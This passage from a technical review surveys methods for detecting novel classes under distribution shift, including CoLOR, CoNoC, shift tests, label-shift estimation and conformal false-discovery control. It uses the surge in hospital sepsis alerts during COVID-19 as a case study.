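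On Amazon Reviews, uPU's AUPRC of 0.51 was close to CoLOR's 0.54. CAC had a higher AUROC than CoLOR on industrial and scientific products (0.74 against 0.68), as did PULSE on pantry goods (0.75 against 0.72). The reviews are not fully separable, and Chaudhari and colleagues take the results on them as evidence that CoLOR tolerates some violation of separability. CoLOR kept its lead in AUPRC, but its score was far below the 0.91 it reached on the more separable scenes.

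### How common the novel class is

When Chaudhari and colleagues varied α on SUN397, CoLOR's lead was clearest below 0.2. Above about 0.3, the other methods rapidly caught up with it in AUPRC.

A separate CIFAR100 experiment suggests how much α matters. With α at about 0.23, CoLOR's AUPRC for the class "man" was 0.79 and the discriminator's was 0.64. In the main experiment, with α at about 0.07, they scored 0.20 and 0.15. A random ranking's AUPRC would also be higher with the larger α, but only about 0.23 compared with 0.07. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways.

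At the other extreme, the methods compared with CoLOR failed when α was below 1%, but CoLOR's lower limit is less clear. Chaudhari and colleagues report that adding candidate shares below 0.02 to its search makes little difference. However, the scores they give for those ranges are identical to scores from their test of the spacing between candidates, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out all candidates below 0.2 did lower CoLOR's AUPRC for one novel class (water, ice and snow), from 0.93 to between 0.58 and 0.74.

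The 1% limit is not universal, and how distinctive a class is can matter more than how common it is. In a trial on Tabula Muris mouse cells, Wald and Saria used a novel cell type that made up 1.1% of the target. CoNoC's AUPRC was 0.76 and the discriminator's was 0.66. For another cell type, six times as common, their AUPRCs were only 0.41 and 0.32.

### CoNoC on patients and cells

Wald and Saria compared CoNoC with a domain discriminator and with a propensity-score method. The averages below are calculated from the raw scores in their supplement:

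| Method | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III AUPRC | Tabula Muris AUROC | Tabula Muris AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNoC | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Propensity scores | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Domain discriminator | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

On the MIMIC-III hospital records, CoNoC had the best AUROC in 12 of 15 runs and the best AUPRC in 13. In the three runs where it didn't have the best AUROC, it was within 0.002 of the best. On Tabula Muris, it had the best AUROC in six of eight runs and the best AUPRC in seven. In the other two runs, its AUROC was about 0.04 below the best, but its AUPRC was the highest.

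The gaps were smaller when the novel class was large. With α at 0.24, the largest value tested, CoNoC and the discriminator had AUPRCs of 0.995 and 0.994. The main paper gives a range of 0.005 to 0.06 for α, which does not match the supplement's values for either dataset.

CoNoC brings no gain when the known classes do not change, as the toy example without a shift showed. Wald and Saria report the same finding for MIMIC-III in their main paper, but the supplement gives details only for the toy example. The SUN397 scores are consistent with this, since the discriminator did as well as CoLOR when there was no shift. Constrained learning is therefore best seen as protection against changes in the known classes, not as a generally stronger detector.

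### Good rankings with too many alarms

An operator also has to decide how many inputs to flag, and CoLOR sets this number by selecting one of its novelty heads. For the water, ice and snow class, with α at about 0.06, Chaudhari and colleagues list the share of target validation images that each head flagged. The selected heads flagged 18%, 12%, 14%, 8% and 18% of the images across the five runs.

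On average, the selected heads flag 14% of target images as novel, more than twice the novel class's share. Even if they found every novel image, fewer than half of their alarms would be correct. At least 8% of the known target images would be false alarms, although the selection rule limits false positives on source data to 1%. The heads still ranked images very well in these runs, with an average AUPRC of 0.92, so an operator who inspected only the highest-scoring images would do much better than one who acted on every alarm.

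The selection step was still useful because training was unstable. In one of the five runs, seven of the ten heads had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.54, which is about chance, but the rule chose a head with an AUROC of 0.95.

CoNoC's estimates of α were also unreliable. Wald and Saria found an average absolute error of 0.44 times the true value on MIMIC-III and 0.76 times on Tabula Muris. With a true α of 7.5%, the average MIMIC-III error would give an estimate of about 4% or 11%.

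A standard estimator, applied to the discriminator's scores, did better on MIMIC-III, with an average error of 0.28. However, it assumes that the known classes have not changed, and on Tabula Muris its average error was 6.60. An error can exceed 1 only if the estimate is too high, so some of the estimates of the novel class's size were many times the true value.

### When the novel class is hard to distinguish

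Chaudhari and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment based on their linear model, in which they could control the strength of the novel signal, r_η. They fixed the size of the background shift, r_μ, at 0.1 and α at 0.15.

| Novel signal r_η | Domain discriminator AUROC | CoLOR AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

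CoLOR did better at every strength, but it fell below chance once the novel signal was only twice the size of the shift. This roughly agrees with the simple model in the section on constrained learning. With 85% of the target known and 15% novel, the turning point in that model comes when the novel signal is √(0.85/0.15), or about 2.4, times the size of the shift.

Chaudhari and colleagues then kept r_η at 1.0 and changed the direction of the novel signal. CoLOR's AUROC was 0.94 when the signal was at right angles to the shift, 0.69 at 22.5 degrees, and 0.29 at about 11 degrees. The discriminator's AUROC at the same angles was 0.51, 0.27, and 0.03. CoLOR can therefore misclassify known inputs as novel when a new class differs from the source in nearly the same way as the shifted known classes do.

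### How far the results can be generalised

The main comparison includes 70 runs of CoLOR under background shift, but they cover only 14 novel classes. They are therefore stronger evidence about how reliable CoLOR is under new random shifts than about how reliable it is on other novel classes, such as a new product defect or a new disease.

All these CoNoC and CoLOR results also come from the methods' developers, and Wald and Saria worked on both. PULSE shows why tests by other researchers would be valuable. It had the highest accuracy on every dataset in its developers' experiments, but in another group's experiments it did poorly on SUN397 even without a shift. The two groups used different data, networks and metrics, so the results could both be right, but a method's rank depends on the test.

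The comparison with large pretrained models is also limited. ZOC, the only zero-shot method in these experiments, uses a smaller CLIP model than the one that supplied features for the other methods. On CIFAR100, its average AUPRC was 0.74, compared with 0.33 for CoLOR. ZOC had an advantage there because its pretraining data probably included babies, rockets and streetcars, while CoLOR's network was trained from scratch. ZOC's AUPRC was 0.96 for streetcars but only 0.32 for butterflies, and on SUN397 it was far behind CoLOR. Chaudhari and colleagues leave a comparison with large foundation models to future work.

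## Diagnosing shift and limiting false alarms in deployment

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that estimates each patient's risk from hospital records. A new kind of patient was arriving while the usual patients also changed. Novelty detectors face the same problem under background shift, although the Epic model is not one itself.

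Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, following nurses' complaints that there were too many. The researchers then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
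|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The cause of the increase in alerts is less certain than its size. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in patient demographics that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that withdrew the model. Wald and Saria attribute the problem to new groups of patients. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible reasons: the patients were sicker, or the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts do not show how many of the extra alerts were false.

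Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients, but this alone cannot explain the share of patients who triggered alerts. If it had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%, but the actual share was 21%. The hospitals must therefore have had more high-risk patients of familiar kinds, patients of a new kind, or both. Wald and Saria note that excluding COVID-19 patients from the alerts was not a solution, because the hospital did not have their diagnoses when they arrived.

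Slower changes also cause false alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients, the model would raise seven more false alarms and miss one more sepsis case in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010.

### Testing whether anything has changed

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides monitoring into detecting a shift in the data, which requires only inputs, and detecting a loss of performance, which normally requires labels. In medicine, labels are often late, costly or unavailable.

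A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests on images. The best overall used the outputs of an ordinary source classifier:

1. Run the classifier on held-out source images and on target images. With ten classes, each image gets ten probabilities.
2. For each class, compare the source and target probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of source images but 45% of target images have a "shopping" probability below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.15.
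3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
4. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes, or 0.005 for ten classes. This division, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false report across all ten tests at 5% or less.

This test detected 47% of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues simulated when it had 100 target images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. They also trained a domain discriminator on half the data and tested whether its accuracy on the other half was above 50%. The discriminator test detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

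Shifts were harder to detect when they affected few images. When they affected 10% of images, the classifier-based test detected 54% of shifts with 1,000 images. The simulated shifts included noise, rotation and the removal of a class, but not the arrival of a new one. A novel class that made up 7% of the data would also affect few images, so failing to detect a shift is weak evidence that no novel class is present.

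A positive result does not mean the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on the same objects from the opposite side. The shift test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An operator who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes.

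*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift tests for raising alarms over harmless changes. Its method, D3M, monitors how much models disagree about the new inputs, and under certain assumptions it provably detects a harmful shift from a finite sample. D3M suits an operator who wants to know whether the classifier still works, but it is less suitable for finding a novel class, because the models can agree on the same wrong label for it.

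### Estimating class frequencies from a classifier's mistakes

If a test detects a shift, the operator can check whether new class frequencies would explain it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate those frequencies from the classifier's outputs alone. The classifier can be inaccurate, as long as its pattern of mistakes is known.

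Suppose that "shopping" and "workplace" each make up half of the source. The method has four steps:

1. **Measure the mistakes.** On held-out source images, the classifier labels 90% of shopping images and 20% of workplace images "shopping".
2. **Count the labels in the target.** It labels 62% of target images "shopping".
3. **Solve for the class frequencies.** If s is the share of shopping images, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.62, so s = 0.6.
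4. **Correct the classifier.** Dividing the new frequencies by the old gives weights of 1.2 for shopping images and 0.8 for workplace images. The operator retrains the classifier with these weights.

With more classes, step 3 becomes a system of linear equations. The method works only if that system has a single solution, so the operator should check that the classifier separates the classes well enough. In the example, step 3 divides by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the two rates were 55% and 45%, it would divide by 0.1, and a sampling error of one percentage point in step 2 would become a ten-point error in s.

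The method also assumes label shift and requires every target class to occur in the source. A novel class violates the second requirement, but the equations still have a solution and give no warning. Suppose the classifier labels 59.5% of the target "shopping". At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Shopping share of known images | Novel share | Workplace images labelled "shopping" |
|---|---|---|---|
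| Label shift | 56.4% | 0% | 20% |
| Novel class, always labelled "shopping" | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Background shift within "workplace" | 50% | 0% | 29% |

A label-shift estimator returns class ratios even when the data have shifted in some other way. To check for label shift, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source images by the estimated class ratios, then comparing their features with those of the target images. Under label shift, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error would produce.

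Suppose shelves appear in 40% of shopping images and 5% of workplace images in the source. After reweighting, about 25% of the source images have shelves. If the target has a novel class of mountain scenes, only about 20% of its images will have shelves, which will show that label shift alone does not explain the difference.

However, the mismatch does not identify the cause. The target would also have 20% if there were no novel class but shelves had become rarer in workplace images, falling from 5% to 0.5%. Other features might distinguish these two explanations, but without an assumption such as separability, no amount of unlabelled data is guaranteed to do so.

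Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting the classifier only when a test detects a shift, because an unnecessary correction can make it worse. The operator also has to choose how far back to look. A longer period provides more data but makes the estimate less current.

### Labelling a small sample

A few labels can settle what unlabelled data cannot. Suppose that 10,000 target images arrive and a detector flags 800. An expert labels a random sample from the flagged images and another from the rest:

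| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Target images | 800 | 9,200 |
| Images labelled | 200 | 300 |
| Novel images in the sample | 50 | 3 |
| Estimated novel images in total | 200 | 92 |

A quarter of the alarms are correct, so about 600 are false. The estimated novel share α is 292 out of 10,000, or 2.9%, and the detector finds about 68% of the novel images. The operator could not have estimated the misses from the flagged sample alone. The estimate of misses is rough because it is based on only three images. Its 95% confidence interval is about 20 to 270 missed images, so recall could be between about 43% and 91%.

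The operator can also use the labels to find what caused the false alarms. Suppose that 130 of the 150 known images in the flagged sample show banquet halls. That implies about 520 flagged banquet halls in the target. If banquet halls made up 1% of the source, the operator would expect only about 97 among all the known images in the target, so they have become at least five times as common. Growth of the whole "shopping" class cannot explain this, because the class already made up half of the source and its growth could at most double the banquet halls' share. The operator has found both a background shift and a novel class, and can add the labelled banquet halls to the training data.

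To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose a more targeted sample: label the images that a domain discriminator most confidently assigns to the target, then check the classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy on the target well, with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. But the sample favours images that look new. If only a tenth of the target has changed, accuracy on this sample may be much lower than accuracy on the whole target, so a random sample is still necessary.

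Audits are easier when the system records what it did. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) introduce MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical model, including its inputs, outputs and, where possible, the patient's outcome. They tested it in Bern on BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. Logs from 212 admissions showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and those who remained stable. The hospital then stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians.

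A fault that clinicians could not see at the bedside also appeared in the same logs. As a patient's last laboratory test became older, BEACON's risk estimate fell, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. An audit limited to alarms would have missed this. In novelty detection, a rule that silences every alarm for a growing subtype would also hide a novel class that resembles it.

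Labelling also has limits because an expert must be able to recognise a novel example, and early in an epidemic there may be no diagnostic test for the new disease.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

Conformal novelty detection chooses which inputs to flag by comparing them with reference examples known to be familiar. It aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are familiar. This rate matters more to an operator than the false positive rate because it describes the alarms that someone has to investigate.

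The basic version splits the reference data in two. One part trains a model that gives each input a novelty score. The other part, the calibration set, shows how high known inputs usually score. With n calibration examples, the p-value of a target input is

p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a target image, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005.

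The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then determines how many images to flag. For m target images and a desired false discovery rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the images with the k smallest p-values. Suppose m is 1,000 and q is 10%. If the 60th smallest p-value is 0.005, it passes because it is below the limit of 60 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.006. If no larger k passes, the procedure flags 60 images. The false discovery guarantee holds on average over repeated batches, so more than six of these 60 alarms could be false.

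The procedure needs no estimate of α and works with any scoring model, although a poor one will find few novel inputs. But it assumes that known target inputs come from the same distribution as the reference data. Suppose banquet halls make up 10 of 999 calibration images and score higher than all other known images. If they make up 200 of 1,000 target images and there is no novel class, each banquet hall has a p-value of at most 0.011. The 200th smallest p-value is then below its limit of 0.02, so the procedure falsely flags every banquet hall.

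Weights can correct this if the operator knows the ratio

w(x) = Pₜ(x | known) / Pₛ(x)

The weighted p-value counts each calibration image and the target image w times, where w is the image's weight. Here w is about 20 for banquet halls and 0.8 for other images. A banquet hall that scores below five of the ten banquet halls in the calibration set would have an unweighted p-value of 0.006, but a weighted p-value of about 0.12, which is no longer suspicious.

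Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, improve the basic method by not splitting the reference data and by extending the guarantee to known inputs that have shifted. Their method trains on all the reference and target data but treats the reference examples and the input under test the same way, so a known input does not systematically score higher than the reference examples.

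E-values can replace p-values in deciding which inputs to flag as novel. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the input is known. Given m inputs and a target false discovery rate q, the procedure flags the k inputs with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(qk). Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, it controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. This is useful under distribution shift because weighted p-values do not guarantee control without further adjustment.

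Lee and colleagues simulated 150 reference points in 50 dimensions and 50 or 200 target points, of which 20% or 40% were novel. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the full method found a larger share of the novel points than the methods that split the data, at every signal strength. They also tested it on prompts for language models, with 2,000 benign prompts as the reference and 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts as the target. The full method generally found more malicious prompts than the basic split method, even when the split method used the scoring model that proved best in hindsight.

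The results under distribution shift are less relevant to most operators. Lee and colleagues generated the shift from a formula and gave the method the exact density ratio. They consider it realistic to know this ratio when researchers selected the reference data using recorded characteristics. For example, a hospital might know that it sampled planned admissions at twice the rate of urgent ones. It would not know the ratio for an unrecorded change, and estimating it would require known target patients.

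A labelled random sample of recent target data can supply those examples. Once the expert removes the novel ones, the rest have the current mix of known inputs and can serve as the reference set without weights. The size of this set limits what the method can detect. With 300 reference images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, so at q = 10% the procedure flags either none of 1,000 target images or at least 34. Using half of the 300 for training would raise that minimum to 67, which is one reason to prefer the full method when labels are scarce.

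### Using a second site to set an alarm limit

When no target labels are available, the comparison that Wald and Saria suggest, with a second hospital thought to have no new patient group, can also show how many false alarms an ordinary change in patients might cause. In the earlier example, the best classifier flagged 1% of the first hospital's records and 6% of the second's. If the first hospital's ordinary patients have changed no more than this, any detector of the same type that flags 1% of past patients should flag at most 6% of ordinary patients now. An alarm rate above 6% is then evidence of a novel group. If the detector flags a share A of current patients and the limit for ordinary ones is F, the novel share must satisfy

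α ≥ (A − F) / (1 − F)

If A is 9% and F is 6%, at least 3.2% of patients are novel. If A is instead 5%, the comparison gives no evidence either way.

The operator should measure the two rates on records that the classifier did not train on, because a flexible classifier can memorise the difference between two samples. Training may also fail to find the best classifier, which would make the limit too low. Using the largest estimate from several comparison hospitals as the limit would be safer than relying on one hospital. In the sepsis case, a hospital in the same pandemic would have been a poor comparison, because it would probably have had the new patients too.

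### Choosing a method

Information from outside the dataset can narrow the possible explanations. Finlayson and colleagues provide a checklist of changes to look for, including new measuring devices, new record-keeping software, a merger with another hospital, new treatments and new diagnostic codes. If alarms rise the week a laboratory changes its test for heart damage, the operator should check the test before suspecting a new disease. Finlayson and colleagues also recommend running a model in a new setting before clinicians see its output, and allow for switching it off temporarily.

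The table matches each kind of change to a method. If the operator does not know which row applies, starting with a labelled random sample is safest.

| Type of shift | Assumption that must hold | Suitable method | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel class only | Known inputs have the same distribution as the reference data | Conformal detection | A known subtype grows and causes false alarms |
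| Label shift, no novel class | Each class looks the same, and every target class occurs in the source | Black-box estimation and reweighting | The method counts a novel class as growth in a known one |
| Label shift and a novel class | Each known class looks the same, and either has telltale inputs or is separable from the novel class | PULSE | The method counts a changed subtype as novel |
| Background shift in recorded groups | The records capture the whole change, and the density ratio is known | Weighted conformal detection | Wrong weights cause too many false alarms |
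| Background shift in unrecorded subtypes | Events that are rare in the source stay rare among known inputs, and the novel class is distinguishable | CoNoC or CoLOR, with labelled checks of the alarms | A rare known subtype grows and looks novel |
| Known inputs of a kind absent from the source | Experts can recognise them as known | Labelled sample, then retraining | Any detector may flag them as novel |
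| New labelling rule, same inputs | Recent labels follow the new rule | Labelled random sample, then retraining | Tests on inputs detect nothing |
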